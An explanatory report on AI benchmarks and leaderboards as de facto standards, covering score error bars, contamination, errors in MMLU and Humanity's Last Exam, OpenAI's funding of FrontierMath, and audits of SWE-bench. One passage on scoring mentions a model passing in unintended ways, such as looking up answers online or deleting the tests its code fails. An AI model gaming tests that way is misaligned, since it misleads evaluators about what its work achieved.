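# Benchmarks and leaderboards as de facto standards for AI systems

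## Benchmarks, leaderboards, model cards and standards: the basics

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or dangerous requests to refuse. Developers publish the scores when they announce new models, and customers, investors and officials read them as evidence of what a model can do. Most of these tests have no legal force and have not been approved by any standards organisation. Even so, a July 2024 investigation by the US news outlet The Markup, *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, found that the industry had embraced several benchmarks as de facto standards because no official test existed.

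### The terms

*Benchmarks 101*, a 2025 primer from Aspen Digital, compares benchmarks to standardised school tests and describes them as usually consisting of one dataset of prompts and another of expected answers. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, uses a definition that also requires a metric and a community of researchers who have adopted the data and metric together as their shared way of comparing methods.

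A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by their scores on one or more tests. A model's rank depends on other models' scores as well as its own, so an unchanged model can fall from first place to fourth in a month if developers publish higher scores for three other models.

A model card, which some developers call a system card, is a document a developer publishes about a model's uses, test results, limits and risks. Developers release many benchmark scores in these cards, and they often choose the tests themselves. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, which The Markup cites, found that leading developers used different tests of responsible behaviour, which made it hard to compare their models' risks.

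An indicator is a number or rank that simplifies complex performance so that people can compare and judge actors. Examples are a country's place in a table of school results and a company's place on a leaderboard.

The word "standard" has two meanings here. A formal standard is a documented way of doing something that a recognised body has agreed on under set rules of consensus. A de facto standard is a practice that most parties follow because others do, though no law or standards body requires it. Adobe's PDF file format, for example, was a de facto standard for years before it became a formal one in 2008.

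### From a set of tasks to a rank

A benchmark's makers have to make many decisions before it yields a score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, sets out most of them. For example, the makers of a hypothetical test of 500 programming problems would decide what ability to measure, where the problems come from, how hard they should be and how many to include. If most of the problems come from one source, that source's quirks will affect the result.

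A language model only produces text, so the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions that let it open files, run code and try again after an error. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. The evaluator also writes the prompt, decides how much the answers can vary randomly and how long the model may reason, and picks a company to run the model. This last choice matters because some companies serve a compressed version of a model, or one that can take in less text at a time, and its abilities can differ materially from the original's.

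Testing models under identical conditions is not automatically fair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Tuning the prompt to each model shows more about what each can do, but makes the results less comparable than using the same prompt for all of them. Tuning also makes it easy to inflate a score by accident, which happens when an evaluator adjusts the prompt on the same problems that produce the final score. The guidance counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only from the remaining 20 to 30%.

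A benchmark also needs a scoring rule. Code is fairly easy to grade because a computer can run it against prepared tests. For essays or medical advice, evaluators often have another language model grade the answer against a written rubric, and they are supposed to compare a sample of its grades with human judgement. A model may also pass in a way the evaluators didn't intend, such as by searching for the answers online or deleting the tests its code fails. Someone has to read the logs and decide whether to count those results.

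The score also depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. Suppose the model solves a given problem in 30% of its attempts, and the evaluator allows five. The average over attempts is 30%. If one success in five is enough for credit, a rule researchers call pass@5, the expected score is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If credit requires at least three successes, the expected score is 16%. If all 500 problems were this difficult, the developer could truthfully publish any of the three numbers for the same model on the same test.

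The developer then publishes a single percentage, with or without the test settings used to produce it, and chooses which competitors' scores to show beside it. A leaderboard ranks systems by these percentages, but the ranks don't show how large the gaps between scores are.

### The sampling error of a score

A model that scores 80% on 500 tasks has solved 400 of them. On another 500 tasks of the same kind it would probably have solved a few more or a few fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, so that ordinary statistics can estimate how far the score would move. Where each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

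SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. With p = 0.8 and n = 500 this comes to 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the model's underlying ability could plausibly lie anywhere between 76.5% and 83.5%.

If a rival model scores 82%, its standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 2.5 points. The interval for the two-point lead runs from roughly −2.9 to +6.9, which includes zero, so the lead may be due to chance. When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends a more precise method, taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the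 lead falls to about 1.8 points, which is still too large to rule out a zero difference. At these scores, a two-point lead would be significant at the 95% level only with about 1,500 questions in the paired comparison, or about 3,000 in the simple one. If an evaluator set aside 400 of the 500 tasks for tuning, the standard error of an 80% score on the remaining 100 would be 4 points.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests contain several questions about one passage, or one question in many languages, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss the whole group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller calculated an error of 1.34 points after allowing for such groups, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. These methods are decades old, but according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for applying them, researchers still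 mostly report scores without error bars.

How wide a score's error bar should be depends on what the score is meant to measure. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider set of similar questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 leading models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers need the generalized figure because their own problems are not in the test.

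### Validity, contamination, saturation and Goodhart's law

Error bars do not correct for a badly chosen set of questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Aspen Digital gives the example of dermatology, where many leading AI models score highly on a widely used collection of skin images. When researchers tested popular models on a different benchmark, which reports results by skin tone, performance dropped significantly on darker skin, where melanomas look different. High scores on the original images therefore did not establish that the models could find skin cancer in patients generally.

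Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge quantities of text from the web. Orr and Kang cite a case in which a common training dataset for language models turned out to contain items from GLUE, a set of language tests. A model that has seen the items may score well on them without being able to solve new ones.

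The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions or answers the organiser keeps from developers. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme due to begin testing in summer 2026, developers submit models and NIST runs them on sealed data, at first in quantum devices, genomics and video. NIST publishes the results but does not endorse any product. The drawback of held-out tests is that outsiders cannot check questions they cannot see. Researchers found that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular graduate-level test, had wrong or unsupportable answers, and such errors would be harder to find in a sealed test.

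A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If five models score between 97% and 98% on 500 tasks, the best solves at most five more than the worst, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for their order.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less useful as a measure once people aim at it. The Netflix Prize is a fair example. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental business, offered $1 million to whoever could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The winning team succeeded in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the combination because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The entry did predict ratings better, and a private test set guarded against entries tailored to the known data. But more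 accurate rating predictions no longer served Netflix's aims as well, partly because teams were competing for the last fraction of a percentage point and partly because streaming had given the company better evidence of what people watched.

### Where the practice came from

Shared tests are older than language models. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored 19.6% on the new data. Highleyman, one of the two researchers, offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage, and called the collection an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".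 The US government took up the idea in 1986, after exaggerated promises had cost AI research much of its funding. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought money back with what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined precise task definitions, shared data and numerical measures of success, with NIST as the neutral examiner. Funders no longer had to rely on researchers' own accounts of their progress, and as Orr and Kang recount, some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. ImageNet later played a similar role for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE for language tasks.

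Datasets usually become benchmarks informally. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's model becomes well known, and later teams must report results on the same data to show that their models are better. The dataset's original purpose can be forgotten in the process. Orr and Kang cite research which found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

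### How a formal standard is made

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, make standards in a very different way. ISO/IEC's *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus here means general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. It need not be unanimous, but it must follow a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

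Under the joint directives of ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026), work on a new standard begins only if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve the proposal and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to supply experts. A working group writes a draft, which normally goes to the committee for at least eight weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair judges when the members have reached consensus. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but may go ahead if they cannot.

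The national standards bodies then vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A negative vote without technical comments does not count. If the draft needs technical changes after this vote, the national bodies vote again. A project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months lapses, unless it receives a single extension of up to a year.

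Benchmarks do not go through a formal standard-setting process. MMLU was for years one of the most cited tests of language models, and graduate and undergraduate students collected its questions from free online sources. Rowan Zellers, lead author of HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday common sense, told The Markup, "It's sort of like we kind of just made these benchmarks up." Governments have begun to publish voluntary advice on running such tests, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presented a draft guide in January 2026, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

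Belleflamme (2000), in *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards*, held that formal standards have higher quality and more legitimacy, while de facto standards, which emerge from the market, develop faster. The National Academies' *New Strategies for New Challenges* (1999) attributed the rise of de facto standards in the information industries to a formal process that was too slow and too open for the firms' purposes. Speed helps to explain why the AI industry did not wait for formal standards, but not why anyone follows the de facto ones. Compulsion cannot fully explain why people follow even formal standards, because their use is also voluntary unless a law or a contract cites them.

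Benchmarks can steer developers, buyers and governments even though nobody enacted them, perhaps partly because of when developers use them. Aspen Digital notes that developers use benchmarks early, when they set a project's goals, and that popular ones influence which research gets money. Habit also matters. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that a widely used benchmark, even a poor one, is hard to abandon because people want to compare each new model with previous ones. A score can also pass for a qualification. The linguist Emily Bender said she would not take a medical question to a language model, but might if someone presented its score on a medical licensing exam as its credentials.

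## Knowledge and mathematics exams: MMLU to FrontierMath

MMLU, which students assembled from free online sources, replaced tests that had become too easy. Researchers released GLUE in 2018 and the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, and the best models matched or outperformed people on each within about a year. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, argued that such tests missed most of the specialised knowledge a model picks up from the web. Their test has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The tester shows the model up to five solved examples and then a new question, and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

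### How MMLU became a launch figure

Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because there was no agreed way to grade free text. This made MMLU cheap to run and gave each model a single percentage score. For comparison with humans, they reported that workers hired online scored 34.5% and estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. They based this estimate on the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile of the original exams, such as 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and made "an educated guess" where they had no scores.

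Three years later, companies were treating that estimate as the score to beat. In December 2023, Google's *Introducing Gemini* advertised a score of 90.0% for its largest new model and called it the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. A Google DeepMind vice president described MMLU to reporters as the "industry standard benchmark", according to Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck*. Mark Zuckerberg soon boasted that Meta's latest Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU", as The Markup reported. Google's margin over the experts was 0.2 percentage points, or about 28 of the 14,079 questions in the test set. That is less than the standard error of a 90% score on that many questions, which is 0.25 points, and the expert figure was itself partly guesswork.

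Companies also ran the test in ways that suited them. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU after letting the model write out its reasoning before answering. The rival scores beside it came from models that had answered directly. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* pointed out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others. OpenAI stated GPT-4o's method in the caption but did not disclose there that the other models had been tested differently.

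Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had never meant the test for bragging rights and had wanted researchers to take the speed of AI progress more seriously. (DT Next reprinted the column as *The next wave*.) But the 2020 paper described the test as likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and companies treated it as one. Once Google had put an MMLU score at the top of an announcement, people would have wondered why a competitor left its own out.

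### Errors in the questions

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) created MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. The experts checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. They traced questions to their original source where they could.

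More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. The sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, so Gema and colleagues adjusted for subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all questions in the test contained errors. That is roughly 900 questions, while the gap between Google's model and the experts was 28.

Many of the faults came from careless copying. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In college chemistry, the extraction software sometimes turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. In one formal logic question, the answer key marks one formula as right and an equivalent formula, with different brackets, as wrong. The law questions assume US law without stating it. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions, about 30 of which had the wrong answer in the key.

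Gema and colleagues then compared ten leading models on all the questions and on the sound ones alone. In virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from eighth among the ten to a four-way tie for first. Describing this as a rise from 16th place overstates the change, because that rank came from a much longer list. With only 43 sound questions left, all ten models scored between 86% and 93%, a spread of about three questions. The study gives good evidence that the answer key was unreliable, but less reason to trust the corrected ranking in any one subject.

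It also found a sign of contamination. A model should score poorly on questions whose official answer is wrong, and most did. In professional law and formal logic, though, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which suggests that they had been trained on the test. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* likewise reported some evidence that GPT-3.5 had been exposed to MMLU. Outsiders could not confirm or rule this out because developers do not release their training data.

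### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 MMLU was saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%, and two harder exams took over much of its role.

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with free use of the web and more than 30 minutes per question on average, while people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a later paper that used the test. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the test came out.

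This selection complicates any claim that a model beats experts on Diamond. The 65% expert score is for the full set, while the two experts who checked each Diamond question scored 100% by construction. Diamond also has only 198 questions, so at a score of 90% the standard error is 2.1 points, about eight times what it is on MMLU.

Hendrycks was also a senior author of the other replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions from subject experts around the world and was intended as the last closed-ended academic test with broad coverage. The organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They tested every proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, 13,000 questions reached human review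 and 3,000 were in the first public release. The organisers also keep a held-out set.

The filter guaranteed low scores at launch, and it probably let errors in. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question goes forward as a hard one. Human reviewers were not well placed to catch such errors because they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, faulted about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers. Scale AI then did its own check and arrived at 18%, according to an update to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

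Scores on the exam still rose quickly. By January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. The article attributes the rise to developers optimising for the test. That effect is hard to separate from general improvement in the models, because both would raise scores.

### What developers chose to report in 2025

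*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The study covers press releases and company blogs but not model cards or research papers. The developers highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of the models and 231 benchmarks in total, which the researchers published as a dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25.

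Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 of those (38.5% of the total) appeared in a single release. AIME 2025, taken from a US school mathematics competition, was highlighted most often, in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Baack and colleagues ranked the tests overall by multiplying the number of developers that highlighted a test by the number of releases in which they did so, then taking the square root. A test that ten developers highlighted across 40 releases scores 20, while one that a single developer highlighted in 40 releases scores about 6. AIME 2025 came first and GPQA Diamond second. Humanity's Last Exam was ninth and MMLU still tenth, five years after its release and a year after the recheck. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese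 ones.

Developers disagreed about what the tests measured. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark, the third most popular, as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes filed it under reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba at one point listed it under "text". GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Announcements usually present its score as a measure of general knowledge or reasoning, although the questions in its Diamond subset cover only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%).

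Companies also write many of the tests. Across the whole dataset, 43.9% of benchmark authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share of authors was 64.5% among those highlighted by Western developers and 46.2% among those highlighted by Chinese developers. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made itself.

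Evidence of errors in Humanity's Last Exam seems to have had little effect on how often it was mentioned. More than 60% of the year's mentions came after FutureHouse published its findings in July, when less than half the year remained. But the findings concerned only chemistry and biology, which together with medicine make up about 18% of the exam. A developer could reasonably have thought the rest, including the mathematics questions that make up 41%, still worth reporting.

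### Whether "standard" is the right word

No single test was common enough in 2025 to count as a de facto standard. Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. If developers chose their tests independently, a buyer comparing two random announcements would have a 22% chance of finding it in both. A standard should also define what is being measured, but developers did not label LiveCodeBench consistently.

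The 63.2% figure overstates how scattered benchmark use is, because it gives a test that one company used once the same weight as AIME 2025. The dataset also includes image, audio and video models, for which a mathematics competition would be pointless, so adoption of AIME 2025 among the models it could test must have been higher than 46.8%. 74.5% of the announcements highlighted at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues studied only one year, so their data can't show whether companies agreed more closely on which tests to report when MMLU was the usual headline number.

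Most developers launch a model with a score on some difficult exam that readers will recognise, and in that sense the word "standard" fits. The choice of exam changes quickly, and 71.9% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 were no more than three years old. Companies are expected to publish scores, but they can choose tests that flatter their models, and they sometimes write the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices". This slightly overstates the case for the handful of shared tests, where a poor score can still embarrass a company, but it is a fair description of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used.

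### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath seemed to address many of these complaints. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written new problems for it, so the problems could not have appeared in models' training data. They are grouped by difficulty, and a model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or formula, which a computer can check. Leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, and Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, thought the hardest might remain beyond AI for several years.

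Epoch AI kept nearly all the FrontierMath problems secret. It had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, most contributors probably believed that only Epoch AI would ever run the test. They did not know that OpenAI was paying for it.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model built to reason at length before answering, with a FrontierMath score of 25%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time, but not that OpenAI could see the problems. OpenAI's access became public in January 2025, after a forum post and the press coverage that followed. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes a user called Meemi, who objected that contributors should have known before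 agreeing to the work that it might help to improve AI models.

Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as the funder. Epoch AI had asked for this permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

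Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. The agreement was verbal, and outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept such a promise. A developer that kept it could still gain subtler advantages by seeing what kinds of mathematics the problems require and by testing successive versions of a model on them to see which changes help.

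### The two o3 scores

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI had taken no part in OpenAI's earlier test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the results may differ because OpenAI used a better scaffold or let the model compute for longer. The two tests also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

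The change of problems probably accounts for only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If o3 had solved those 45 and none of the others, it would still have scored 15.5% on the set of 290. The rest of the gap could come from the scaffold and the extra computing. Epoch AI did not accuse OpenAI of training on the answers. But someone choosing a model in December 2024 could not have known that the advertised score depended on a test set-up they might not be able to reproduce.

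In November 2025, Epoch AI let models read and write ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, because they kept reaching the limit. It retested only a selection of recent, high-scoring models, so older scores still reflect the lower limit.

Later results give some indication of whether access to the solutions helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI held all 290 non-public problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This counts against a large advantage, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed, because OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems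 in the first three tiers, and the 10-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

### The corrected test and its saturation

By mid-2025 the original tiers were no longer hard enough, so Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that mostly came from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor spent several weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI's website said AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. These details come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 non-public problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

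The test itself then turned out to contain many errors. OpenAI found more than it expected while testing its models, according to QbitAI, and Epoch AI began an audit. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's page for the revised test of June 2026, 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, including 43 in Tier 4.

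This error rate is far higher than MMLU's, even though professional mathematicians wrote the problems. The problems are much harder to check, and most people who could have checked them were not allowed to see them. OpenAI was well placed to notice the mistakes because it was the only developer that held most of the solutions, though this access also made it an interested party. For the 19 months before the revision, companies and journalists had quoted scores on a test in which two out of five problems contained errors. If every error had affected the expected answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58%.

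The correction seems to have raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's account as reported by Digital Applied (2026). Errors that penalise every model about equally can leave rankings intact, but they still make a statement such as "AI can solve half of these problems" inaccurate.

On the revised Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Two of the 43 problems are public and do not count, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41, three more than Fable 5. It also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

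OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score in its opening paragraph, rounded up to 98%. A company was once again advertising a result on an exam it had funded and partly owned. OpenAI's access to the problems probably matters little in this case, since Anthropic's Fable 5 had come close without such access. Tier 4 had lasted 14 months, less than half the time ISO and IEC allow for a formal standard to reach its final approval stage.

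Epoch AI's next test has no answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To score, an AI has to prove or disprove one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because nobody has the solutions, sponsors can't see them in advance, and a model can't lose points to an error in the key. The conjectures are public, and each model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68.

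## SWE-bench: a coding test adopted, replaced and rejected

SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) was for several years the best-known test of AI coding. As with FrontierMath Erdős, a computer grades the answers, but programmers originally wrote SWE-bench's checks to confirm particular bug fixes in their own projects, not to grade anyone else's work.

### How a task is made and graded

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers work together on open-source software. Users report bugs there by filing issues. Programmers propose fixes by submitting pull requests, which contain changes to the code and often new tests to show that the fix works. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's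 test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped any case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It has to write a patch, or set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check whether the bug is gone. It also runs tests that passed all along, typically about 50, to check whether the patch broke anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

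Jimenez and colleagues considered whether models might have learned the fixes from their training data. Most models scored about the same on fixes from before and after 2023, which the researchers took as a promising sign. But the scores in that comparison were all below 5%, too low for memorisation to show up clearly. The researchers also pointed out that they could keep adding new issues that were not in any model's training data, but the version the industry adopted was a fixed list.

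### OpenAI's 500 verified tasks

OpenAI was interested in SWE-bench because of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The ability to do software work unaided was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used to track that ability. Under an early version of the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model's risk medium or lower after adding safeguards. A test that understated a model's abilities could therefore make the model look safer than it was.

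SWE-bench understated models' coding abilities. In one task, the issue reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the project's developers chose in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail correct solutions, with many tasks in both groups. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks.

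GPT-4o, then an OpenAI flagship, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks might explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Most of the remaining tasks were small repairs. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training, since all of them came from public code.

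Verified still spread quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed on it for small leads. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. OpenAI also continued to use coding results in its safety decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company does not release a model that reaches "high" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

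### The audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

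They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that were missing from the issue. For example, the tests for one task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that fixes the bug without a function of that name fails at once. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the model had not been asked to do. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in sympy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

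Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which would be nearly 300 tasks.) A model that solved every other task and none of the 82 would score 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, was only 13 or 14 tasks short of that ceiling. The standard error of such a score is about 1.8 points, so the small leads that companies were advertising near the ceiling were very weak evidence that one model was better than another.

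The true share of flawed tasks is probably higher than 16.4%. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could find overly strict tests but few overly lenient ones. The ceiling on scores isn't absolute, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 points to a score, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

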